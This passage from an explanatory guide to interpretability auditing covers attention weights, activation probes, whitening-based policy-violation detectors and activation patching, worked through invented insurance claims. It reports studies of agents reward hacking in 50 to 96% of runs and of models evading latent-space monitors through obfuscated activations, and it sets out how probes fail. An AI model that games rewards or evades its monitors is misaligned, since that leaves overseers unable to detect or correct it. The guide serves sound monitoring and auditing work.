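This analysis is still laborious. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) notes that the number of feature pairs can grow with the square of the number of features, so a hundred active features at each of two positions give 10,000 pairs. A behaviour may also be spread over several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found that one head attended to the previous token more than any other head did, but parts of the same behaviour appeared in other heads. Kamath and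 colleagues had to alter about 3 to 10% of heads to test one mechanism, and suspect that when one head stops attending, a later one compensates. Their method also explains a token's attention score but does not fully explain its attention weight, which depends on the scores of all the competing tokens.

Even a complete account of why a head attended to a piece of text would not show what information the head took from it. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* points out that the features that determine the attention can differ from those that determine the output. For example, a head might attend to a doctor's remark because it contains a date, but also pass on the diagnosis.

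### What the auditor may write about the remark

Attention heads never draw on later positions, so an auditor can rule out any influence of the doctor's remark on what the model computed before reaching it. If the letters come last in the file, the model processed every invoice without any information from the remark. From the remark onwards, the attention weights show where heads could have drawn on it and how strongly, which gives the auditor a list of possible routes for its influence.

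If one head stands out, the auditor might write: "At the last position, head 7 in layer 52 put 31% of its attention weight on the tokens of the doctor's remark. It could have moved information from there to the position where the model produced its answer." The auditor could not conclude from the weights that the information concerned depression, that it favoured REVIEW, or that later layers used it. To find out, the auditor would have to replace the head's output with its output on a file without the remark, and see whether the answer changes.

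If every head gave the remark little weight, the auditor may report that too, but not as evidence that the model ignored it. Bibal and colleagues cite models that relied on a forbidden attribute while giving it little attention. The most the auditor could write is: "We found no head with a large weight on the remark. This does not establish that the remark had no effect on the decision."

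## Using probes to detect facts and policy violations in activations

Attention weights show which positions a head could draw on, but not what information it took from them. To find out what the activations contain, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations, such as whether a claimant has a history of depression. Training the probe does not change the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the technique to Alain and Bengio, who used it in 2016 to find out what a simple classifier could recover from a trained model's layers. Developers have since used probes as monitors that run alongside a model and flag suspicious cases.

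The insurer's auditor might want a diagnostic probe to show whether a particular fact was available to the model when it decided, or a monitoring probe to search a year's decisions for policy violations. The second task is more ambitious because violations are harder to label than diagnoses and may also be rarer.

### From labelled files to a tested probe

Suppose the insurer now redacts all mental-health information before the model receives a claim, and the auditor wants to know whether the model still infers it from prescriptions and other remaining details. A doctor with permission to read the original files labels 2,000 of them by whether the claimant has a psychiatric history. The insurer runs the redacted versions through the model and records the activations, so the auditor can work without opening a file.

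Labelled examples are often scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on as few as one to ten positive examples to detect spam and dishonest answers. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Using hundreds or thousands of negative examples, rather than matching the number of positives, raised the AUC of the best probes by about 0.05. Doubling the number of positive examples with ones written by GPT-4o-mini helped about as much as doubling it with real ones. Multiplying the number by ten or twenty this way made the probes worse, apparently because they learned the style of the synthetic text.

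Next the auditor chooses a layer and a token position. The last position is a natural choice because the model produces its answer there, but a probe can also use the average or maximum over all positions. Tyagi and Heimersheim used layer 20 of one model and layer 50 of another, and noted that nobody knows in advance which layer is best for a given concept. An auditor who tries all 96 layers should compare them on a separate set of files, because the best of 96 results will look good partly by luck.

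A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation a by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w · a + b, p = 1 / (1 + e^−score)

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is close to 1 for files with a psychiatric history and close to 0 for the others. For example, if an activation had only two numbers, 2.0 and 0.4, and training had produced w = (0.8, −0.5) and b = −0.2, the score would be 1.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.2 and p would be 0.77. The score depends only on how far the activation lies along w, which is why researchers say that a probe finds a direction. A simpler way to find a direction is to subtract the average activation of one group from that of the other. Either way, running the probe takes almost no extra computation, as *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) points out, because the model has already computed the activations.

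The auditor then sets a threshold for p and tests the probe on files not used in any earlier step. No claimant should have files in both the test set and the earlier data, or the probe may succeed by recognising people. Suppose the test set has 200 files with a psychiatric history and 200 without, and the probe flags 170 of those with a history and 20 of those without. Its sensitivity, the share of real cases it flags, is 85%. Its specificity, the share of other cases it leaves unflagged, is 90%.

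These figures mean little without a comparison. If a classifier that only counts words in the redacted files does as well as the probe, the auditor has learned that the redaction is poor, but not much about the model. The model's output can also provide a strong baseline. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) compared probes that detect a model's factual errors with a baseline that used only the probabilities the model gave to its own words. The baseline had the higher AUC in the five largest of seven small models (0.752 against 0.671 for Qwen2.5-7B, for example), but the probes had the advantage of working before the model had written anything.

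### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

A probe can also pass its test because it is a capable learner, regardless of what the activations represent. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb, then compared the results with a control task. The control task assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

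| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same network, much narrower | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The neural network probe was no better than the linear probe at the real task but far better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was lower (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest this is because the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise.

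Researchers have used such controls ever since and have adapted them to other shortcuts. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a control task exposed six false positives. The probes seemed to recover which colour a model would name for an object, but there were only about eight colours, and in one Llama model the probe scored 0.82 on the real labels and 0.88 on random ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a state taken from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the result. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for one model and 0.26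 for the other.

The insurer's auditor could run the same check with clinics, because a probe for psychiatric history may have learned which clinics treat psychiatric patients. The auditor should suspect this if the same type of probe can learn a random label for each clinic almost as well as it learns the real psychiatric-history labels. Comparing claimants within one clinic is a more direct test.

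Hewitt and Liang's measure of selectivity assumes that the representations contribute nothing to the control task, but they may contribute a lot. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the model, and the probe learned the control task's random tags with 74% accuracy. This made it the least selective probe by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to investigate a probe, but it doesn't prove that the probe has failed.

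### Readable but not used

Even a selective probe shows only that a property is available in the activations, not that the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a grammatical property by trying to remove it. They trained a linear classifier to recover the property from BERT's activations and deleted the directions the classifier relied on. They repeated this on what was left until no classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. They then used the altered activations for BERT's word predictions. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

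| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could detect phrase starts in BERT's activations with 85% accuracy, but BERT predicted words just as well after this information was removed. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt BERT's predictions. Six properties is a small sample for a correlation, but the phrase-start result alone shows that a model does not necessarily use information that a probe can detect.

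BERT may still use phrase starts. Elazar and colleagues removed them only from the last stage before word prediction, and suggest that the model may have used them earlier. When they hid the word BERT had to predict, as in its training, removing phrase boundaries did slightly reduce accuracy. A large effect can also be misleading. Removing the grammatical relations between words took 738 directions and cut word prediction accuracy from 94% to 7%, but removing 738 random directions cut it to 12%, so most of the drop could have come from the number of directions removed.

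An auditor can also remove too little. Ablating a single direction "is not a necessity test", according to the full title of *Refit the Probe* (2026). Elazar and colleagues had to delete 36 directions before a probe could no longer detect where phrases start, so an auditor who deletes one and sees no change has probably left the information in place. Training a new probe after the deletion would show whether it is still there.

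Failure to read a property from a model's activations is also inconclusive. The colour-naming experiments in *Steerable but Not Decodable* used function vectors, which make a model carry out a task when researchers add them to its activations. The vectors worked on most of the models, but no decoder the researchers tried could recover the colour information. The researchers inserted the vectors themselves, so this result does not prove that models normally rely on unreadable information. But it counts against Elazar and colleagues' assumption that a model can't use a property if a probe for it does no better than chance.

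For the redacted files, a good probe would be evidence that the psychiatric history was recoverable from the model's activations, which would be a serious finding about the redaction. Testing whether the history changed any decision requires causal tests, which alter the activations and rerun the model.

### Measuring distance from compliant cases

Training a probe to detect policy violations requires examples of violations, which few companies have in quantity. One alternative is to record activations from compliant cases and flag any that are far from them. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*, a December 2025 paper summarised by Papernotes, takes this approach.

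The researchers started from the rules in DynaBench, a collection of dialogues for testing whether an AI agent keeps to a company's policies. GPT-4.1 wrote prompts for each rule and a pair of responses to each prompt, one compliant and one violating, and a GPT-4.1 validator checked them. The researchers then passed the compliant examples through a second model and computed, at each layer, the average activation μ and the covariance Σ, which records how much the activations vary in each direction. Whitening subtracts the average from a new activation x and rescales it so that compliant cases vary equally in every direction:

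y = W(x − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

The score is the length, or norm, of y. If it exceeds a threshold τ, the method reports a violation.

The rescaling matters because compliant activations can vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose they typically vary by 4 units in one direction and by 0.5 in another. A new activation 4 units from the average in the first direction scores 1, which is ordinary. One only 2 units from the average in the second direction scores 4, which is very unusual, even though its unscaled distance is smaller.

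A few hundred examples are not enough to estimate how activations vary in thousands of directions, so the method keeps only the few directions in which compliant cases vary most. Its results changed little as the number kept varied from 10 to 50. But dropping the other directions may cause the method to miss some violations. If it kept only one direction in the example, it would drop the one with the small spread and miss the more unusual case.

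The "training-free" method requires no network training, but it still needs labels. The researchers used a small set of compliant and violating examples to pick the layer and to set τ where sensitivity minus the false-positive rate is largest. They also sorted the policies into categories and computed separate averages and scalings for each, because the best layer differed between categories, such as rules on leaking information and rules on transactions.

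DynaBench comes from *DynaGuard* (2025), which used it to train guard models that check dialogues against whatever policy the user supplies. Papernotes gives these F1 scores on it, out of 100:

| Method | Model | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | GPT-4o-mini | 70.1 |
| Language model as judge | Qwen3-8B | 60.7 |
| Trained guard model | LlamaGuard-3 | 20.9 |
| Trained guard model | DynaGuard-8B | 73.1 |
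| Whitening | Mistral-7B | 66.8 |
| Whitening | Llama-3.1-8B | 75.6 |
| Whitening | Qwen3-8B | 78.4 |
| Whitening | Qwen2.5-7B | 86.0 |

The best result is uncertain because a comparison with other distance measures reports a lower score, 82.2, for the same method and model. The lead over DynaGuard-8B is 12.9 points with the higher score and 9.1 with the lower. Whitening scores highest either way, but GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and a current judge would probably do better. DynaGuard-8B scored 73.1 with its own written verdicts, while whitening its activations gave 80.6, so its activations evidently contained information about violations that its verdicts did not reflect.

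τ-bench tests whether agents make the correct tool calls, in this case for an airline. On synthetic data for this task, whitening beat DynaGuard-8B and the GPT-4o-mini judge. On records of real agent runs, it reached an AUC of 0.87. When the activations were already available, whitening took 0.03 seconds per response, compared with 1.47 for the judge. If another model had to process the text first, it took about a second.

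The method might detect only the topic of a breach rather than the breach itself. The paired responses partly guard against this because both answer the same prompt and so share a topic. But the score measures distance from compliant examples in general, so a response in an unusual format or another language could be as distant as a violation. GPT-4.1 may also write its violating responses in a recognisable style. The real agent runs are better evidence on this point than the synthetic dialogues.

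A more basic difficulty for the insurer is that the calibration examples are texts that GPT-4.1 wrote and another model processed, so the violations are visible in the text. The method might well catch a chatbot that discloses a diagnosis to the wrong person. But the insurer's model answers with a single word, and the output REVIEW is the same whether or not the diagnosis contributed to it.

### Google's policy probes

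In *AASE* (Activation-based AI Safety Enforcement, 2026), Google researchers trained probes on labelled examples. AASE has separate components for harmful content, prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an agent processes) and company policies. The researchers tested seven models from three families. The policy component, Activation Policy Compliance, had an AUC between 0.97 and 1.00 on three company policies.

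An AUC that high is impressive only if the examples were hard to tell apart. Suppose a bank's policy forbids investment advice. If all the violating examples mention shares and all the compliant ones are about opening hours, a probe that detects only the topic of shares will have an AUC of 1.00. The abstract does not give the source of the labels for the three policies, so they may have come from synthetic dialogues. It names a public benchmark for each of the other components, but not for the policies.

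To prevent this, AASE uses paired contrastive training, which is meant to separate the relevant signal from topic and style. In the bank's case, a suitable pair would be two conversations about shares, one explaining what a share is and one recommending that the customer buy some. This remedy is sensible, but it needs testing on equally well-matched pairs, preferably from real conversations. Until such results exist for the three policies, the high AUC is weak evidence that the component detects breaches and not just topics.

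The prompt injection results show why an auditor should ask for false alarm rates as well as detection rates. *AASE* reports that the probes caught all 262 attacks on every model, with AUCs from 0.88 to 1.00. If a threshold catches every attack and flags a fraction f of harmless cases, the AUC must be at least 1 − f. So for the model with an AUC of 0.88, catching every attack meant flagging at least 12% of harmless cases, assuming both figures describe the same data.

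### Probes for agents that break rules

Agents that carry out long tasks offer a closer parallel to an audit, because their violations can be hard to see in what they write. In reward hacking, a model finds a way to score well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) did this in 50 to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark.

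Goodfire's researchers obtained a direction by subtracting average activations on simple synthetic code examples, and found that activity along it accompanied reward hacking. They report that their probes work well beyond their training data and catch cases missed by a language model reading the agent's reasoning. If a probe transfers from simple code to long agent runs, that would be good evidence that it learned more than the style of its examples.

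To show that the direction represents a real concept, Goodfire looked for internet texts that activate it strongly. One describes manufacturers who design processors to do well on speed tests, and another describes a program that cheated by hiding information in an image. These texts support the claim that the direction relates to cheating, but they also show that it responds when a model only processes text about cheating. An insurance model might activate it while processing a fraud report, without breaking any rule, so an auditor would want to test the probes on cases where a model handles such material honestly.

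Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in these results. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes it as backed by Anthropic, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists it among the outside organisations that assess OpenAI's models. These ties don't make the findings wrong, but the findings would be more useful as audit evidence if a group without a commercial interest replicated them.

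In a December post for Anthropic's interpretability team, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that monitoring activations is becoming more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems this way. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An auditor with less access to the model and less experience of it has no reason to rely on them more.

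### How many flags are right

Suppose the insurer's model makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 violate the policy, and the auditor has a probe with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. The probe flags 90 of the 100 violations. It also flags 2% of the 9,900 compliant decisions, which is 198. Of the 288 flags, 90 are right, or about 31%. In general, if p is the share of decisions that are violations:

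share of flags that are right = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

The result depends heavily on p. With 1,000 violations instead of 100, 83% of the same probe's flags would be right, but with 10 violations only 4% would be. If half of all decisions were violations, as in the least affected of Goodfire's tests, 98% of flags would be right. A probe that performs well on agents that cheat often may therefore be nearly useless on a model that rarely breaks its rules.

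If the auditor knows nothing else about Ms Brandt's claim, a flag raises the probability of a violation from 1% to 31%. That justifies a closer look but not an accusation. The probability after a flag is higher if violations are more common among people who complain. Only 10 of the 9,712 unflagged decisions are violations, so the absence of a flag is also informative.

The usual ways of choosing a threshold can increase the number of false flags. Suppose one threshold gives a sensitivity of 90% with 10% false positives, and a stricter one gives 70% with 1%. The rule used in the whitening method selects the threshold with the largest difference between the two rates, which here is the looser one (90 − 10 = 80, compared with 70 − 1 = 69). Among the insurer's 10,000 decisions, the looser threshold would produce 90 correct flags and 990 false ones, and the stricter one 70 correct and 99 false.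 An auditor who has to investigate every flag would usually be better off with the stricter threshold.

The auditor must also know the probe's specificity precisely. If a probe raises no false flags on 200 compliant test files, the usual 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate is still 1.5%, which would mean about 148 false flags among the 9,900 compliant decisions. Most flags in practice could therefore be wrong even if the probe scores perfectly on a small test set.

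Developers reduce the number of false flags by checking twice. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind independently arrived at similar designs, in which probes that use little compute screen all traffic and a language model that uses more examines only what they flag. If this second check had the same error rates as the insurer's probe and made its mistakes independently, 81 correct flags and 4 false ones would remain. Assuming independence is optimistic, since a confusing file may well mislead both. The design also poses a problem for this audit, because whoever examines the flagged claims has to be allowed to read them.

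### How probes fail, and how the failure shows

A probe that has learned topic or style instead of the intended property does well on ordinary test data but badly on matched pairs, in which a violation and a compliant case share the same subject and format. The auditor can check for this by testing the probe on such pairs and by reading the compliant cases with the highest scores. If nearly all of those cases mention depression, for example, the probe is detecting mentions of depression.

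A probe may also stop working because the inputs change. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi found that an ordinary typo rotated the direction a probe relies on by 43 to 56 degrees at the altered token, even though the model's response stayed substantially the same. Most of the effect disappeared within about ten tokens, so a probe that uses one position is more vulnerable than one that combines many. The insurer could cause a similar problem by switching to scanned letters. A typical sign is an abrupt change in the average score or the number of flags when nothing about the decisions has changed. Testing the probe on a new set of labelled files will show whether its sensitivity has also fallen.

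Models can also come to evade such detectors, as Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, demonstrate.

Long files cause different errors depending on how the probe combines positions. If it averages over all positions, sensitivity falls as files get longer, because a ten-token remark makes up only 0.2% of the average in a 5,000-token file and the probe may miss it. If it takes the highest score at any position, specificity falls, because every additional token is another chance for a false alarm. If each token independently has a one in 10,000 chance of causing one, the probe falsely flags a 500-token letter about 5% of the time and a 5,000-token file about 39% of the time. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately for short and long files will reveal either problem, while a single average across all files may hide it.

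The labels used to train and test a probe can also be wrong. Goodfire's examples of reward hacking include copying a memorised solution and recognising that a task is an evaluation, though many people would not call the latter cheating. If two people often disagree when they apply the same written definition to the same cases, even high probe accuracy has no clear meaning.

The insurer's rule on mental-health history is particularly hard to turn into labels, because a single run does not show whether the model used the history. The auditor could create labels by deleting the history from each file and checking whether the answer changes. A probe trained on these labels would predict whether the history affects the answer, not just whether it is present. For Ms Brandt's claim, though, the probe would offer only a guess based on other people's files, which is weaker evidence than rerunning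 her file without the remark. If the model may have inferred the diagnosis from a prescription, the auditor has to change the activations directly.

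## Testing whether a component drove the decision

A probe can show that a diagnosis was available to the insurer's model, and attention weights can suggest which head moved that information. An auditor has to change what the head does and run the model again to find out whether it affected the answer. Ablation removes a component's contribution or replaces it with an uninformative value, such as an average. Activation patching replaces an activation with the one the same component produced on a different input.

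### Two files and three runs

The two logits in Ms Brandt's file are close together, so another invented claim is easier to follow. Mr Weiss claimed for a knee injury, and one of his medical letters also mentions past treatment for depression. Someone with permission to read the file makes a counterfactual copy in which the letter mentions a broken wrist instead. Replacing the remark works better here than deleting it because, if the new remark has the same number of tokens, all later tokens keep their positions and the auditor can match the activations of the two runs.

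*PatchLens* (2026) describes the basic experiment as two prompts and three runs. For Mr Weiss they might go like this:

1. The auditor runs the model on the original file and saves the activations. The REVIEW logit minus the PAY logit is +2.0, so the answer is REVIEW.
2. The auditor runs it on the counterfactual file. The difference is −1.0, so the answer is PAY.
3. The auditor runs the counterfactual file again, but replaces the output of head 7 in layer 52 at the last position with the output saved from the first run. The model recomputes everything that depends on it. The difference is now +0.5.

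The usual score is the share of the gap that the patch restores:

share restored = (patched − counterfactual) / (original − counterfactual) = (0.5 + 1.0) / (2.0 + 1.0) = 0.5

The head restored half the gap, but this figure depends on the measure. The probability of REVIEW is 0.88 in the first run, 0.27 in the second and 0.62 in the third, so the patch restored 58% of the gap in probability. An auditor who looks only at the printed answer sees it change from PAY to REVIEW, which makes it seem that the head restored the whole gap. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that switching between logits and probabilities can even change which components rank highest.

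A head can restore a high share just by passing on a result that earlier layers computed, and head 7 may have done only this. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a patched activation carries the contributions of all the earlier components that fed into it. In the extreme case, patching the whole residual stream at the last position after the last layer always restores 100%, because the model computes the logits from that activation.

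### What to put in the activation's place

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists zeros, averages, random values and activations from another input as possible replacements. Zeros are the simplest, but zero has no special meaning for an activation. If a head's output normally varies between 4 and 6, setting it to 0 may disrupt later layers regardless of what the head was doing. An average over many claims is closer to normal, but it still removes everything the head carries about this claim, including facts unrelated to the diagnosis.

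Some researchers instead add random noise to the vectors of the input tokens and check which saved activations repair the damage. The result is sensitive to the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that a model could recover the right answer without any saved activations when the noise was slightly lower than in the original experiments. They recommend swapping inputs instead, as does *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which found that the choice of replacement and measure could change the conclusions. That paper tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards.

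Swapping inputs keeps the model closer to its normal operation and isolates one difference, but it doesn't test the effect of anything the two files share. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two prompts about which countries Angela Merkel and Joe Biden lead. Patching between them finds the components that distinguish the two people, but not the ones that make the model answer with a country. Similarly, a head that compares Mr Weiss's invoice total with the 10,000-euro limit would score zero, however much the decision depends on it, because the total is the same in both files. To test that head, the auditor needs two files with different totals.

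### Restoring an answer and breaking it

The third run above puts an activation from the original file into the counterfactual run, which tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer REVIEW. The auditor can also do the reverse and put the counterfactual activation into the original run. If the model then stops answering REVIEW, the original activation was necessary to keep that answer.

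Suppose that two heads carry the diagnosis to a later MLP, which pushes towards REVIEW. Following Heimersheim and Nanda's analysis of such circuits, the results depend on how the MLP combines the two:

| The MLP responds if | Restoring one head | Breaking one head |
|---|---|---|
| either head delivers the diagnosis | Brings REVIEW back | Has no effect |
| both heads deliver it | Has no effect | Removes REVIEW |

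An auditor who tests in only one direction could miss both heads. In the second row, the head that the auditor restored carries the diagnosis, but the output doesn't change because the other head is still missing. *PatchLens* therefore goes too far when it takes an unchanged output in a restoring test to mean that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere.

An ordinary patch affects everything that comes after it. If patching a head and patching a later MLP both change the answer, the head may act through the MLP, or it may act directly on the answer while the MLP only amplifies or dampens its effect. Path patching distinguishes these cases by letting the new activation reach one chosen component and giving all the others what they would have received without the patch. It requires many more runs, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large units, such as the residual stream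 at one layer, and moving to single heads and paths later.

### Exact runs or gradient estimates

GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads each, so patching every head at just one position takes 9,216 runs. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from one run on each file and one gradient calculation:

estimated effect = (a_original − a_counterfactual) · g

Here a is the head's output in each run, and g is the gradient of the logit gap with respect to that output in the counterfactual run. The estimate assumes that the gap changes at a constant rate between the two activations.

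A gradient estimate of a patch's effect often doesn't match the effect measured by running the patch. For example, a neuron might stay at zero until its input exceeds 1 and then rise in step with it. If a patch raises the input from 0.5 to 3, the neuron's output rises by 2, but the gradient at 0.5 is zero, so the estimate is also zero. Gradient estimates are a sensible way to shortlist heads, but the auditor should run the exact patch on a head before naming it in a finding, and should not rule out a head because its estimate is low.

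### Other components compensate

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated the layers of a 7-billion-parameter model one at a time while it answered 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced each layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts and compared two measures of importance. The direct effect is what a layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls after the ablation, once the change has passed through all later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since later layers would also lose information they needed.

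They found two reasons. When they ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together made up for about 70% of what the ablation removed. If the insurer's model behaved the same way, ablating a layer that adds 1.0 to the gap would reduce the gap by only 0.3, and the auditor would underestimate the layer's contribution by more than a factor of three. Other researchers had suspected that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random, but this model was trained without it.

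The direct effect is also an imperfect measure, because it can include output that the next layer erases. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in ordinary runs, without any ablation. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, many layers partly reversed what the previous layer had added. These corrections occurred on nearly every token, but numbers, dates and punctuation, which are common in insurance claims, had more of them per token than ordinary words. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and removing the output could even make the next layer push in the direction the missing layer would have taken. The researchers caution that such extreme changes put the model in states it never normally reaches.

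An auditor should report both the direct and the total effect. The direct effect is what a component contributed in the run that produced the decision, before later corrections. The total effect is how the decision would have changed without the component. If one adjuster rejects a claim that a colleague would otherwise have rejected, the outcome would have been the same without the first adjuster, but most people would still hold the first adjuster responsible.

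### A patch can open an unused route

Researchers often want to patch only part of a head's output, such as the direction that encodes a diagnosis. Some search automatically for a direction whose patch changes the answer as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a direction found this way may play no part in the model's normal computation.

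The arithmetic is easiest with an activation of two numbers. The first differs between files with and without a diagnosis, but later layers don't use it. The second can change the answer, but it is 0 for both files. The activation is (2, 0) for the original file and (0, 0) for the counterfactual. The auditor patches only the direction halfway between the two axes, v = (0.71, 0.71). The original activation extends 1.41 along v and the counterfactual extends 0, so the patch adds 1.41 × v to the counterfactual activation and produces (1, 1). The second number is now 1, a value it had in neither run, and the answer may flip. If it does, the auditor would wrongly conclude that v carries the diagnosis to the decision. The patch turned a difference in the first number, which later layers don't use, into a change in the second, which was the same for both files.

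Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in GPT-2. They used unfinished sentences about two people, such as Mary and John, that stop just before naming the person John gives something to, so the correct next word is "Mary". The direction was in an MLP layer and seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further checks, so they don't reject the method altogether.

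Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the search method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and consider these directions to be facts about how a network represents information. Makelov and colleagues had tested a direction by removing the part that later layers ignore and checking whether the patch still worked. Wu and colleagues applied this test to a direction that both sides accept as genuine, in a toy network. The direction kept only 20% of its effect, so the test would have wrongly rejected it. They also report that in the name task, patches in the MLP layers produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases, whereas GPT-2 solves 91.6%. They interpret this as a failure to find any structure, illusory or genuine.

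Their reply undermines the test and weakens the evidence from GPT-2, but the two-number example still holds. People who only want to control a model may not care whether a route was dormant before they used it, but an auditor has to, because Mr Weiss's complaint is about the run that took place. In the example, replacing the whole activation would reveal the mistake, because (2, 0) has no effect on the answer. This check can fail if the same activation also contains a genuine route.

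A similar problem affects edits to the model's weights. Researchers had used patching to find the layers where a model seemed to store a fact, such as the city where a landmark stands, and then edited those layers to change the fact. In 2023 Hase and colleagues reported that edits also worked in layers where the fact did not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation based on their proof that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to making a small edit to the weights, so an edit can also work by activating a dormant route. If the insurer edits layer 40 and the model stops reacting to diagnoses, the edit may have fixed the problem, but its success isn't evidence that layer 40 was the cause.

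### Several explanations can fit the same behaviour

After patching many components, researchers often propose a circuit, a subset of the network that reproduces a behaviour by itself. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted the circuits that pass this test in a network small enough to search completely. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and was trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The search found 85 circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly. Each had on average 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, giving about 45,500 explanations in all. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for them inside the network. Both fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

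The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, which gives some hope for language models. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toys and that the problem may not occur in large models, but they think anyone who expects it to disappear should explain why.

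Preferring the simplest circuit does not always narrow the candidate explanations to one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves this for a network in which two nodes, A and B, copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing only A and one containing only B both reproduce the output and are equally simple. A further intervention can distinguish between the explanations. If a researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts the output correctly in every such test. In a large model, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. The paper concludes that a patch's effect has a definite size, but that a large effect doesn't establish that a mechanism is located in that component.

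This has already caused confusion. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their results could not be compared directly because their methods differed.

### Structure in untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability methods find things that aren't there. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, which did not correct for the number of tests, found signals in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional content of the photographs. To demonstrate a similar problem in AI, the paper compares probes trained to tell positive from negative film reviews using BERT's activations with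 probes trained the same way on 100 copies of BERT whose weights were random. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing, but none did significantly better than the probes on the random copies.

Random networks preserve much of the information in their input, so this failure is most obvious for probes. The paper cites work by Sutter and colleagues in which methods that use interventions also produced explanations for random networks. An auditor who searches thousands of heads and reports the best one should therefore find out how good the best result would be by chance. The paper proposes running the whole analysis on B randomised copies of the model and computing:

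p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real model) / (B + 1)

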